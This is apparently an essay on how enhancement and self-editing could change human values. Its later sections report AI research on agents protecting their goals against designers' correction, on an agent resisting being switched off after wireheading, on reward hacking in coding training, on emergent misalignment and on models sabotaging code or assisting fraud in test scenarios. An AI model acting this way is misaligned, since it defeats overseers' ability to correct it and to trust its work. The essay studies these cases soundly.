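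If small changes to a story can change how people judge one unfamiliar option this much, their present intuitions are unreliable for many such options. They are least reliable when two things that people value conflict for the first time. They may be more reliable about extremes. For example, hardly anyone would leave the machine for prison. When K. Inglis asked people at a Chinese university about a future in which everyone was attached to a machine that gave them constant pleasure and no other experiences, only 5.3% thought it worth aiming for. But some may have rejected it partly because they imagined that constant pleasure would be boring.

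Twenty years passed before Kolber suggested reversing Nozick's question, and another 16 before De Brigard published his experiment. In the meantime, many philosophers treated their first reaction as a refutation of hedonism. An enhanced person might think much faster, but she could also face thousands of new options, many of which nobody had examined.

Removing the bias might not make everyone agree, either. Carlsmith's friends who sincerely endorse experience machines might change their minds after more thought, but he sees no evidence that everyone would reach the same answer. If people would still disagree, there is no single human verdict on the machine for an enhanced person to discover, and she could do great harm by imposing her own.

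### The reversal test

Status quo bias could affect how people judge enhancement before anyone has tried it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines this bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. The paper cites a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with a reliable supply chose to keep what they had, as did 58% of those with an unreliable one. Only about 6% of each group preferred what the other group had.

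Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test that Benson-Tilsen uses to defend human intelligence amplification. Most people who worry that cleverer humans would invent worse weapons or oppress everyone else don't want to put lead in the water to make humans less intelligent. They must therefore believe that the present level of intelligence is better than any level slightly above or below it. Bostrom and Ord ask them to explain why. If they can't, status quo bias probably influenced their opinion.

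One possible reason to keep average intelligence where it is is that any change would be disruptive. Bostrom and Ord respond with a double reversal test. Suppose a poison enters the water supply and will lower the average IQ from 100 to 90. Nobody can remove it, but everyone takes a safe gene therapy that permanently adds 10 points, so the average stays at 100. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so the average will slowly rise to 110. Bostrom and Ord ask whether the government should add more poison to keep it at 100.

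Almost everyone would say no. But without the poison, the therapy would have taken the population from 100 to 110. Someone who accepts the rise when the poison disappears should also accept it when doctors cause it. Schools would have to adjust to cleverer children in both cases, so the story accounts for the disruption.

The weak point of the double reversal is that people may refuse to poison the water because doing so is horrible, not because they approve of an average IQ of 110. Bostrom and Ord ask only about consequences, but the experience machine shows how hard it is to put other concerns aside. Caviola and colleagues list omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by doing nothing. In the story, doing nothing leads to higher intelligence, so the double reversal may replace a bias against enhancement with one in favour of it.

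The test is also less informative about large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. Suppose society would do best with an average IQ of 130, and equally badly at equal distances above and below that. A rise from 100 to 110 would then be an improvement, and both tests would give the right answer. But an average of 160 would be no better than 100, and an average of 205, Benson-Tilsen's target for individuals, would be as bad as 55. The story about the water supply gives no way to find this out.

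### Whether people and institutions fit the present level

Another reply is that the present level of intelligence isn't a coincidence, because people and their institutions have adapted to it. The human heart is about the right size for the body because natural selection worked against hearts that were much too large or small, and perhaps intelligence is similar.

Bostrom and Ord think this argument fails for intelligence. Modern life rewards abstract reasoning far more than life on the savannah did. Large brains use a lot of energy and make birth dangerous, but food is now plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can perform caesareans. Evolution may never have produced some useful combinations of genes. It also favours whatever helps people leave descendants, which can include cruelty, so even a perfectly adapted level of intelligence might not be best for human welfare.

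These are good reasons to doubt that human intelligence is at its best possible level, but weaker reasons to think that raising it alone would be safe. Natural selection adjusted the heart's size relative to the body, and doubling the size of either without the other would be fatal. Intelligence may likewise need to stay in proportion to self-control or sympathy. Benson-Tilsen's example of a three-year-old with an adult's strength shows the same kind of mismatch.

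Institutions also depend on people's abilities. A good lock is easy enough for its owner to use but too hard for most burglars to pick. If everyone became much less able, owners would be locked out of their homes, and if everyone became much more able, burglars would get in. Either change would be bad until someone redesigned the lock. Bostrom and Ord regard such problems as one-time harms to weigh against permanent benefits.

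That is reasonable if society survives long enough to adjust. *HIA and X-risk part 2* describes a case in which it might not. AI research often depends on difficult ideas, which cleverer people would produce faster. Regulating it depends more on explaining the danger to the public and giving politicians time to understand it and negotiate, and most of those people would not have been enhanced. Researchers could therefore get too far ahead for regulators to control them. If this led to a disaster, it would not help that the harm happened only once.

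The reversal test is harder to apply to values. Suppose Joan thinks she would be a worse person if she cared less about strangers, and also if she cared more, because she would then neglect her mother. She is judging both changes by her present values, which favour the balance she has now, so her view needn't be status quo bias. She might still wonder whether her upbringing happened to give her exactly the right balance, but changing that balance would also change the standard by which she judged the result.

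### Experiences that change the person choosing

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't make some choices in the ordinary way, by imagining what each option would be like for them, considering how likely each outcome is, and picking the option with the best prospects. This is because some experiences teach people something they could not have learned in any other way, as when someone blind from birth first sees colour, and some also change what a person cares about most. Paul's main example is having a first child, and her most vivid is becoming a vampire. A person can't know what being a vampire is like until she becomes one, and becoming one would also change her preferences.

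Better information would help with only one of the argument's two problems. If Joan is considering an implant that would give her a new sense, she can't give the experience a value because she can't imagine it. If the implant would also change her values, she could know exactly how she would feel and still not know whether to judge the result by her current values or her new ones.

Joan could ask people who already have the implant. She could learn whether most of them are glad they got it without knowing what having it is like. Paul objects that a person who relies on such reports is no longer choosing from her own point of view. A more practical difficulty is that the experience has changed the people she would ask. In Paul's story, your friends have all become vampires and warmly recommend it, but the change itself could have caused their approval.

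Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that people give weight to both their present values and the values they may come to have. Suppose Joan's life is now worth 3 by her present values. Life with the implant would be worth −5 by those values but 8 by the values it would give her. If she gives her later values a weight of *w* and her present values a weight of 1 − *w*, the implant is worth 8*w* − 5(1 − *w*), which is more than 3 only if *w* is greater than about 0.62. The difficulty is in choosing the weight, because Joan has only her present values to choose it with.

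Elizabeth Barnes's answer is more useful for refusing an unfamiliar option than for accepting one. A woman may not know what motherhood would be like, but she can know that she doesn't want the change in priorities it would probably bring. Similarly, Joan can refuse an implant that would make her indifferent to her patients, even if she doesn't know how indifference feels. But she would sometimes be wrong to refuse, as the planter who despised abolition would have been if someone had offered to make him more compassionate.

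Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), points out that people often acquire new values gradually and on purpose. A student who takes a music course may not yet love classical music, but she has some idea of what she is missing and works towards appreciating it. Joan could do the same if her enhancement came in small steps, but an edited embryo couldn't.

Paul's own solution is for people to decide whether they want to find out what a new life is like and who they would become. This suits someone considering parenthood, because her friends can at least tell her that most parents still care about other people. The first person to receive a radical enhancement would have nobody to tell her what to expect. Later recipients could ask her how it had changed her, but they should ask her family too.

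## What people would do with the power to edit their own motives

If Joan could edit her own motives, she could change her values on purpose instead of risking a change as a side effect. She could also protect her current values from drift if she wanted to keep them. According to a well-known argument about AI systems, any competent agent would want to keep its values.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

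In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies unless someone deliberately counteracts them. He explained one of these, the tendency to protect one's own goals, in a lecture published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). Suppose an arsonist tries to give a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. The agent can foresee that it would then burn books, and it resists because it judges that future by what it wants now.

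The argument assumes an agent whose goals are clear enough that it can tell which changes would harm them. The agent must also predict how its changed self would act and judge the result by its present goals. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to work hard at this. A small mistake in rewriting its goals could make a system act badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence, so it would study itself closely before changing anything.

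Omohundro allows a few exceptions, in which an agent might change its own goals. It might give itself a desire for revenge, even revenge that would leave it worse off, and let its rivals see this to deter them from attacking. Self-Aware Systems (2013), Omohundro's website, adds that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated one might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

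These cases are meant to be rare for machines, but people make a similar bargain whenever they take a well-paid job that they expect to make them callous. Enhanced people competing with one another might face a worse version. If the most ruthless negotiators won all the contracts, the others would have a reason to edit out their pity, even if they would all rather keep it.

### Which values judge the future

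Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics. In their model, an agent repeatedly acts on the world and chooses the goals it will have next. A utility function, which represents its goals, gives each step a score from 0 to 1. Later scores count for less, because the agent multiplies them by a discount factor γ for each step of delay:

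value = first score + γ × second score + γ² × third score + …

The agent picks the option with the highest value, but which option that is depends on whether the agent scores them by its present or future goals. Suppose Joan's patients are doing fairly well, and by her present values each day scores 0.7. She could take a pill that would make her perfectly content with anything. She would then score every day 1, but she would also neglect her patients, so by her present values each day would score only 0.3. If γ is 0.9, a constant daily score adds up to ten times that score in total.

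| Type of agent | Whose goals score the future | Foresees acting differently | Value without pill | Value with pill | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The later agent's | No | 7 | 10 | Takes it |
| Ignorant | The present agent's | No | 7 | 7 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present agent's | Yes | 7 | 3 | Refuses it |

Everitt and colleagues name three types of agent that can change their own goals, which they call hedonistic, ignorant and realistic. They prove that a hedonistic agent does best by its own measure if it changes its goals to give every outcome the highest score. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its interface and uses it to set its score permanently to 1, after which it has no reason to win. An ignorant agent doesn't seek such changes, but it may damage itself by accident because it doesn't realize that changing its goals will change its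 later behaviour. A realistic agent makes only changes that are harmless when judged by its original goals.

Joan probably gives some weight to both her present and her later values. She would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her patients, but she might move to a village she finds dull because she expects to grow fond of it. Pettigrew's compromise also weighs present and later values together. If Joan gave her later values a weight of *w* and her present values a weight of 1 − *w*, the pill would be worth 10*w* + 3(1 − *w*), and she would take it if *w* were above about 0.57.

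Even a realistic agent can fool itself without changing its goals. Everitt and colleagues note that their chess program might tamper with the board it sees so that it appears to be winning. Similarly, Joan could keep her compassion and buy glasses that made every patient look comfortable. She would refuse the glasses if she valued her patients' comfort, but not if she only valued seeing them look comfortable.

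Protecting goals perfectly also has drawbacks. If its designers gave a realistic agent the wrong goals, it will resist their attempts to correct them. If they meant it to keep learning what to value, it may rewrite itself so that it stops learning. The planter who believed in natural masters would likewise have protected his values from correction.

### Wanting to want something else

Joan may have no single set of goals to protect. Suppose her wish for promotion conflicts with her devotion to her mother. Each gives her a reason to weaken the other. If she edits her motives after a sleepless night at her mother's bedside, she may choose to weaken her devotion, and a week later she might not want to undo the change.

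People have desires about their own desires, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called second-order desires in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He describes an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but wishes he didn't, and a willing addict, who is glad to be addicted and would try to restore the addiction if it faded. With the power to edit motives, the unwilling addict would remove his craving, while the willing addict would make sure he kept his.

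In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes explains why an agent of Omohundro's kind would have no such conflict. If it wants to cure cancer, continuing to want this makes a cure more likely, so it also wants to keep wanting it. Byrnes thinks that people's desires about their own desires come mostly from Approval Reward, his proposed innate drive to be well thought of. They want the desires that would impress their friends and heroes. If their friends admire people who grow and change, they are happy for their own values to change, and nothing in this process pushes them to preserve their original values.

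If Byrnes is right, how people would edit their motives depends heavily on whom they admire. A young man who looks up to ruthless businessmen may be ashamed of his compassion and want to get rid of it. Byrnes also expects reflection to help people act on the desires they approve of rather than on their urges, and he thinks the changes could be larger in an AI system with a similar drive because it would have more ways to modify itself. An enhanced person who could edit her motives would also have more ways to change herself.

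The desire a person approves of isn't always the better one. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed an example in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps his friend Jim escape slavery. Huck has grown up believing that this is theft from Jim's owner, and he is ashamed that he is too weak to hand Jim over. By Frankfurt's account, Huck's sympathy is an unwanted urge. If he could have edited his motives, he might have removed it and sent Jim back.

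### How well people foresee their own changes

Goal protection also requires foresight, and people seem to have too little of it. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 for *The End of History Illusion* (2013). They asked some how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others how much they expected to change over the next ten. At every age, people reported more change over the past decade than people ten years younger expected over the next. In another experiment, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

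People may exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and his colleagues checked this for personality against a study that had tested the same Americans about ten years apart, and the comparison suggested that people's forecasts of future change were too low. The researchers had no such check for values. Kiley and Vaisey found few lasting changes in people's opinions across repeated interviews, so the forecasts about values may be less mistaken than they look.

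Someone who underestimates how much she will change has less reason to keep her options open. At 25, Joan might have fixed her motives permanently to suit the life she had then, much as people get a tattoo of a partner's name. She might also make an edit out of ignorance, expecting it to be minor.

### Gandhi and the pills

*Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, an essay by Scott Alexander, shows how a person who dislikes the end result could still reach it. Someone offers the pacifist Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die. Then he is offered a million dollars to take a pill that would make him just 1% less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and the money could save lives, and then he gets the same offer again.

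Alexander supposes that any version of Gandhi would accept becoming up to 5% more murderous, but no more. The original Gandhi therefore plans to take five pills and stop. But after five pills, he has only 95% of his original pacifism and is willing to go down to 90%, so he would accept the sixth.

A hypothetical example shows why each step looks worthwhile. Suppose each pill pays Gandhi $1 million and removes one percentage point of his pacifism, and that losing *k* points from his current level seems as bad to him as losing 0.1 × *k*² million dollars. To the original Gandhi, five pills bring $5 million and do $2.5 million of harm. The fifth is just worth taking, since it adds $0.9 million of harm, but the sixth would add $1.1 million.

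| Pills already taken | Harm of the next pill to the original Gandhi | Harm of the next pill to the Gandhi who has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| 5 | $1.1 million | $0.1 million |
| 10 | $2.1 million | $0.1 million |
| 50 | $10.1 million | $0.1 million |
| 99 | $19.9 million | $0.1 million |

Each Gandhi in the last column expects a profit of $0.9 million from taking the next pill. After 100 pills he has $100 million and no objection to murder, which the original Gandhi would consider a net loss of $900 million. The small changes in Joan's concern for strangers could add up in the same way, but they were side effects, while Gandhi chooses each of his changes and someone pays him to continue.

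A realistic agent would see all this in advance and refuse the first pill, which would keep Gandhi safe but make him miss out on a good deal. Alexander suggests that Gandhi commit to a limit before he starts. For example, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took more than five pills. Using the numbers above, once Gandhi had 95% of his pacifism left, he would value five more pills at $2.5 million, so he would stop if he stood to lose possessions he valued more than that.

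The penalty has to be something the later Gandhi still cares about. A threat to hurt a stranger would stop the original Gandhi, but it would weaken with every pill. If Joan were editing her compassion, she would do better to stake her house than a stranger's safety.

The line at five pills is somewhat arbitrary, and once Gandhi has taken the pills, he would like to move it to ten. Alexander calls such a line a Schelling fence, after the Schelling point, an option that people settle on because it stands out. A fence works if the person treats crossing it as giving up on limits altogether. Alexander gives the everyday example of a man who means to stop playing a computer game at midnight but then decides to play for ten more minutes, and decides the same thing every ten minutes until morning.

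### The young Russian

The British philosopher Derek Parfit described a different kind of commitment in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking for the land is someone else.

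Parfit uses the story to ask whether the middle-aged man could release his wife from the promise. Usually the person who received a promise can release the person who made it, but his wife may feel that she made hers to a young man who no longer exists. Keeping it would mean refusing what her husband asks of her now.

The nobleman acts before he has the land, while he still wants to give it away. Anyone who expected enhancement to change her would also need to act beforehand. An embryo couldn't do this before being edited, and its parents could only make such arrangements on its behalf.

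Binding a later self protects bad values just as well as good ones. A young landowner who despised the peasants could have signed a document to stop himself from ever freeing them. Even a good commitment can become a mistake, for example if the older nobleman learns that a corrupt official will seize any land he gives away. The young man would have wanted to take this into account, and his wife can do so if her promise leaves her some discretion, but Gandhi's friend, who only counts pills, can't make such exceptions.

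However, discretion is a weakness if the later person is very persuasive. An ordinary woman might be unable to resist a husband who could out-argue everyone alive, and he might sincerely believe his arguments. Joan could choose several trustees, require a year's delay before any change, and let them hear her reasons only in writing. She could also forbid exceptions for the few values she was surest of. These precautions would also slow good changes, which matters less if the old values are already decent.

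### What people say they would change

People cannot yet edit their motives at will, but researchers have asked which traits they would alter. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether healthy young people would take drugs to improve themselves. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), people rated reflexes and rote memory the least fundamental of 19 traits, and empathy and kindness the most fundamental. Their most common worry was that they would no longer be authentic.

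Riis and colleagues found that people's reluctance to take a drug that would change traits such as kindness disappeared when an advertisement described the drug as enabling them to be who they really were instead of enhancing them. Almost any change could be advertised that way, so people's apparent preference for sharpening their memories and leaving their kindness alone is less reassuring than it seems. Brain stimulation gave Mr B. a passion for Johnny Cash, and he experienced the new taste as his own.

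*Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair with brain stimulation* (Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues, 2018) tested the pattern again with 894 people and an imaginary device that had no side effects. The study covered eight "core" traits, including kindness, empathy and mood, and eight "peripheral" ones, including memory and mathematical ability. On a scale from 1 to 5, about half the participants rated how likely they would be to use the device on themselves, and the rest rated how likely they would be to use it on other people.

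By the study's estimates, people were about 0.17 points less willing to alter core traits than peripheral ones in themselves, but about 0.18 points more willing to do so in others. These effects cancelled out, so whether a trait was core or peripheral made no difference overall. The first difference supports the earlier finding, although it is small.

Parents who edit an embryo are altering someone else, so they might not feel the reluctance that would keep them from changing their own characters. They might make their children kinder, but they might also choose to make them more obedient or more devoted to the parents' cause.

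Moral doubts may not hold people back much in private. In the 2008 studies, people who thought an enhancement was morally acceptable were more likely to want it legal, but not more willing to take it. But in a study of 1,328 people, Haslam, Yaden and Medaglia found that thinking in moral terms made participants less willing to improve their thinking ability, especially by brain stimulation (*Moral Framing and Mechanisms Influence Public Willingness to Optimize Cognition*). Perhaps people's moral views affect such decisions mainly when someone reminds them of the moral question.

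### Whether people want to be kinder

These surveys all asked about new technology, but for *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin simply asked 800 people how much they wanted to change various traits. They also asked 958 people who knew those participants well. Both groups wanted less change in honesty, compassion and fairness than in anxiety, sociability and productiveness. This was still true after accounting for people's current traits, so it wasn't only because people thought they were honest enough already. According to Beautiful Minds' *Why is the Self-Help Industry so Self-Focused?*, people most wanted to be less anxious, depressed and angry, and more creative, productive and sociable. Only about 9% made becoming more compassionate a priority.

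An earlier version of *What's in It for Me?* (2025), titled *People Prioritize Well-Being Over Morality in the Context of Self-Improvement*, reports that people most wanted to improve traits they expected to make them happier and help them achieve their goals, and that they expected moral improvement to help less with this. In a review, Leach and Iyer suggest that people's wish to stay consistent and think well of themselves can also outweigh their wish to become better.

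People may still welcome moral improvement when they don't have to rank it against other things. In *Moral Migration*, most participants wanted to feel more concern for others and, especially, to get better at seeing things from other people's point of view. Over 15 weeks, those who wanted this tended to improve faster than those who didn't. But participants rated themselves, and someone trying to become more empathetic may be quick to see signs of success.

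Together, these studies suggest that most people would leave their concern for others roughly as it was and would first edit their anxiety, bad moods and laziness. If so, their values would be stable mainly because changing them was a low priority, which isn't much protection if an employer or a rival gives them a reason to change. The surveys also asked only about improvements, and someone who wouldn't take a pill to become kinder might accept one that slightly reduced their guilt.

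### Drugs that weaken appetite

GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide, are the closest thing to a motive editor in wide use. They imitate a hormone that the gut releases after meals, and people who take them feel less hungry and think about food less. Most people who take one to lose weight are like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, in that they want to eat but wish they wanted to eat less. The drug brings their appetite into line with that wish.

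The drugs affect other motives too. In a trial by Hendershot and colleagues (2025), 48 adults with alcohol use disorder who weren't seeking treatment received weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide craved alcohol less and drank less on the days when they drank, but they didn't drink on fewer days. Among the few who smoked, those on the drug also cut down on cigarettes. Xie, Choi and Al-Aly (2025) studied more than 200,000 American veterans who had started a GLP-1 drug for diabetes, and found that they later had somewhat fewer problems with alcohol, opioids and other drugs than similar patients. The Hendershot trial is much smaller but is better evidence of cause, because the veterans' treatments weren't assigned at random.

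Chen and Macosko (2026) explain how one medication could have so many effects. Hundreds of groups of cells in the steering subsystem have receptors for GLP-1. Together, these groups influence how rewarding a drug feels, how unpleasant it can be, and how strongly a former user is drawn back to it. Receptors in the learning subsystem affect cravings and responses to places and objects a person associates with the drug.

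This helps someone who wants to quit several things, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to edit one motive and leave the rest alone. If the same receptors help make other pleasures rewarding, a drug for overeating might also reduce a person's interest in music or friends. The clearest worry has been about mood. After a review of trials found no increased risk of suicidal thoughts, the US Food and Drug Administration asked manufacturers in January 2026 to remove a warning about them from the weight-loss versions. But suicide risk is a crude measure of motivation. Hendershot's trial measured drinking and craving, so it could have missed a participant becoming slightly less interested in her work.

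So far, drugs like semaglutide seem to change what people crave much more than what they value. Their effects also wear off. In an extension of one large trial, people regained about two-thirds of the weight they had lost within a year of stopping semaglutide. This is frustrating for patients, but it means that a person who disliked her new motives could get the old ones back by stopping the drug.

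### Urges, values and contentment

Judging by the evidence, removing unwanted urges is by far the most likely use of this power. Millions of people already pay to weaken their appetites, and being less anxious or angry is among the most common wishes. Removing these urges would often do good. A man who no longer craves alcohol may be better able to act on his love for his children. The main danger is that people would remove a useful urge, such as Huck's sympathy or the guilt that keeps Joan giving to the food bank.

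Fewer people would strengthen the values they endorse, although Joan might well give herself more patience with her mother. The risk is that a strengthened value would outweigh the others and be harder to weaken again. Suppose a man who admires loyalty doubles his own loyalty to a political movement. If his sister later asks him to reduce it, he will feel that she is asking him to betray his friends. He would have become more like Omohundro's book-loving agent, and others would find it hard to change him back. But he could still be disappointed in the movement, and if it started to harm people he cared about, he would have a reason to reconsider.

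Someone who had made herself content with anything would have no such reason. Few people seem to want such contentment when they see all of it at once, judging by how many refuse the experience machine. But they could reach it gradually, mostly through edits that are popular individually. Joan might remove her anxiety in March, her guilt in June and her grief the following year, and each time the remaining discomforts would bother her more by comparison. Unlike Gandhi, she wouldn't need a bribe, because each edit would itself make her feel better.

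Contentment would therefore be the hardest of these changes to reverse, even if the technology made reversal easy. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways an agent might behave once it has given itself the highest score for everything. It may care only about surviving to keep enjoying those scores and resist anyone who interferes, or it may not mind being switched off. If Joan were content and didn't mind interference, she would let her brother undo the edits, but he might not notice that anything was wrong because she would never complain.

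A drug that wore off every few months would give Joan a protection that Gandhi lacked. Her guilt and grief would return for a while, so she could judge the past few months while feeling them, before deciding whether to take another dose. She would have to arrange these breaks before the first dose, preferably with someone else holding the supply, because afterwards she would see no need for them.

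## How far the comparison with trained AI systems holds

Joan cannot store a copy of herself in case her edits go wrong, but a company that trains an AI system can store many copies, change one, and compare it with the rest. Researchers can therefore watch apparent values break down in AI under conditions that nobody could impose on a person. How much they can learn about people from this depends on which parts of AI training correspond to which parts of a human life.

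### What corresponds to what

Developers usually train a language model in two stages before deployment, which is its release to users. First the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people. Then developers give it questions and tasks, score its answers, and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more likely. Two other processes have shaped humans in a similar way.

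| | Developers train a model | Evolution shapes a species | A person grows up |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's weights | The species' genes | Connections in the person's brain |
| What becomes more common | Whatever scores well | Whatever leaves more descendants | Whatever her innate drives reward |
| The result | The model's values | Innate drives and an ability to learn | The adult's values |
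| Deployment | Release to users | Life in conditions unlike the ancestral ones | Adult life |

Culture most resembles a model's training text, since it supplies the rules and ideas a child absorbs. Upbringing also provides rewards, because praise feels good to a child with an innate wish for approval. But a child chooses some of her own books and friends, and she keeps learning all her life, whereas most models' weights stay fixed after release.

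Byrnes argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that training an AI is more like a person growing up than like evolution. He compares the genome to the code that developers write before training starts, and evolution to an automated search for better settings, which developers may not run at all.

The comparison with evolution suggests that developers could train a model for one purpose and get a mind with quite another, since natural selection never gave people the aim of leaving as many descendants as possible. The other comparison, with learning during a person's lifetime, involves a more precise process. Natural selection favours some sets of genes over others once a generation, while a brain can adjust within seconds of a reward. A person's values should therefore follow her rewards more closely than they follow reproductive success, and they seem to, though the match isn't exact. Byrnes,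 for example, doesn't want cocaine, although it would be very rewarding.

Developers have finer control over an AI system than evolution or parents have over a person. The AI researcher Quintin Pope points out that developers can calculate how to change a model's weights to improve a score even if they don't know how the model works inside. He thinks there are many such differences, and that they make evolution a bad guide to AI.

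Byrnes defends part of the evolutionary comparison with a story about a demigod called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago. She wants them to reproduce successfully, so she gives them drives such as a taste for sweet food and a dislike of injury, and checks that the design works in Africa. When she returns today, people still eat when they are hungry and most still want children, but they also explore virtual landscapes and take drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. Byrnes says we can't tell whether she should be pleased, because many different aims would have led her to the same design. She would certainly be surprised, even though she chose every drive herself. People editing human genes would know far less than Ev about what they were making, but they would start from a design that has already been through those 100,000 years.

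### Whether ability or good values generalize further

In 2022 Soares predicted that some AI system would eventually master subjects such as physics and biotechnology far beyond its training, and that it would stop behaving well at the same time. He called this a "sharp left turn". His argument relies on the asymmetry Carlsmith also discusses, that the world corrects false beliefs but not bad goals.

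Pope and Millidge argue the opposite. People generally find it easier to know what they want than how to get it, so a model that learns from people can learn preferences about things nobody can yet do. Byrnes gives the example of a super-plague, which he doesn't know how to make but firmly opposes making.

The same reasoning should reassure Millidge about enhanced people, since Joan already opposes super-plagues and needn't change her mind when she learns how to make one. He could reply that developers can train a preference into a model directly, while children may reject what adults teach them. The argument is also strongest when a new ability serves a purpose people already have views about, such as killing. Joan's opposition to killing gave her much less guidance about stopping one of two identical computer games.

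One commenter on Soares's essay thought the answer depended on what the system was supposed to have learned. The commenter expected a willingness to accept correction to generalize very badly, ordinary values fairly well, and ways of weighing values against one another best of all. The commenter argued that any mind with several learned values has to settle conflicts between them, and would do so by looking for cases in which a proposed compromise badly violates one of the values, much as philosophers look for counterexamples. This is a reason to expect enhanced people to reflect in a recognizable way, but two people who reflect in the same way can still reach different conclusions, as Joan might have done about the duplicate game.

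If the commenter is right, enhanced people are in a better position than AI systems in one respect, because nobody's plan requires them to obey. But their sponsors couldn't count on them to do the work they were created for.

Byrnes thinks the two sides are partly imagining different amounts of supervision. He describes progress as a loop in which people generate ideas, select the ones that make sense, and build on them. Each turn creates options and ways of thinking that nobody had before. A human who checks every step of an AI system's work can say what she wants as each new option appears. But if the system runs the loop alone for a long time, its idea of being helpful has to survive many changes in how it understands the world, and Byrnes leans towards pessimism about that case.

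AI agents already run a limited version of the loop. In an experiment that Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, agents look for ways to retrain misbehaving models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes five agents that work in parallel, read a shared survey of earlier research, propose methods, and post their results for the others to build on. However, the winning ideas are chosen by test score, and a monitor has to approve each agent's code.

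Enhanced people would be at the unsupervised end of Byrnes's range. They would be created to have ideas that nobody else can have, so ordinary people could not check every step. Byrnes also mentions another attitude to such minds, trusting the process without knowing where it will lead, as people already do with their grandchildren. This trust is more reasonable the more the new minds resemble earlier generations, and a child with an IQ of 205 would resemble them less than most children do.

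### Emergent misalignment

The best-known example of values generalizing strangely in AI comes from an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned (further trained) several finished models on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had a security flaw, without any warning about it. They then asked the models questions unrelated to programming, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some in favour of enslaving humans. It had given none before the fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

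*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the data presented the insecure code as educational. This suggests that the models learned more from the apparent malice of the answers than from the flaws in the code. A model learns to imitate many kinds of character from human text, and training it to deceive programmers might make it imitate a malicious character in general.

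Newer results complicate this explanation. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a model without the extra training gave no misaligned answers. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.75% to 5.25% of the time, and versions trained on the supposedly harmless educational data did so 4.5% to 8% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the educational data may not be worse than the insecure code, but it doesn't look harmless.

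The effect can also depend on trivial features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it and found that a few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, though much of this apparent improvement depended on answer length. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning the same, they could make models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. They suspect that some reported misalignment reflects quirks of the data and tests rather than a stable change inside the model.

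Misalignment can also emerge without any attempt to cause it. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used coding tasks from the real training of Claude Sonnet 3.7. Some tasks had loopholes, such as letting a program stop early and send a success signal without passing the tests. Models that learned such tricks went on to misbehave more broadly. The three remedies were blocking the cheating, making the training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case so that it doesn't learn to cheat against people's wishes.

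These remedies may be less complete than they look. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026), inoculation prompting and two kinds of additional training suppressed emergent misalignment on the usual test, but the misalignment came back when a prompt resembled the original bad training.

Not every surprising choice comes from bad values. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experimental scenarios in which leading models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. A company that wants its model to stay out of whistleblowing disputes would count the coaching as a failure. Yet when Joan's childhood honesty leads her to report a safety flaw, most people would say her values have generalized well.

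### Whether people show anything similar

People sometimes slide from one kind of wrongdoing into others. A clerk who falsifies expenses for her boss may come to think of herself as someone who bends rules. On Byrnes's account of pride, if she starts to admire people who get away with things, she may want to be like them at home as well as at work.

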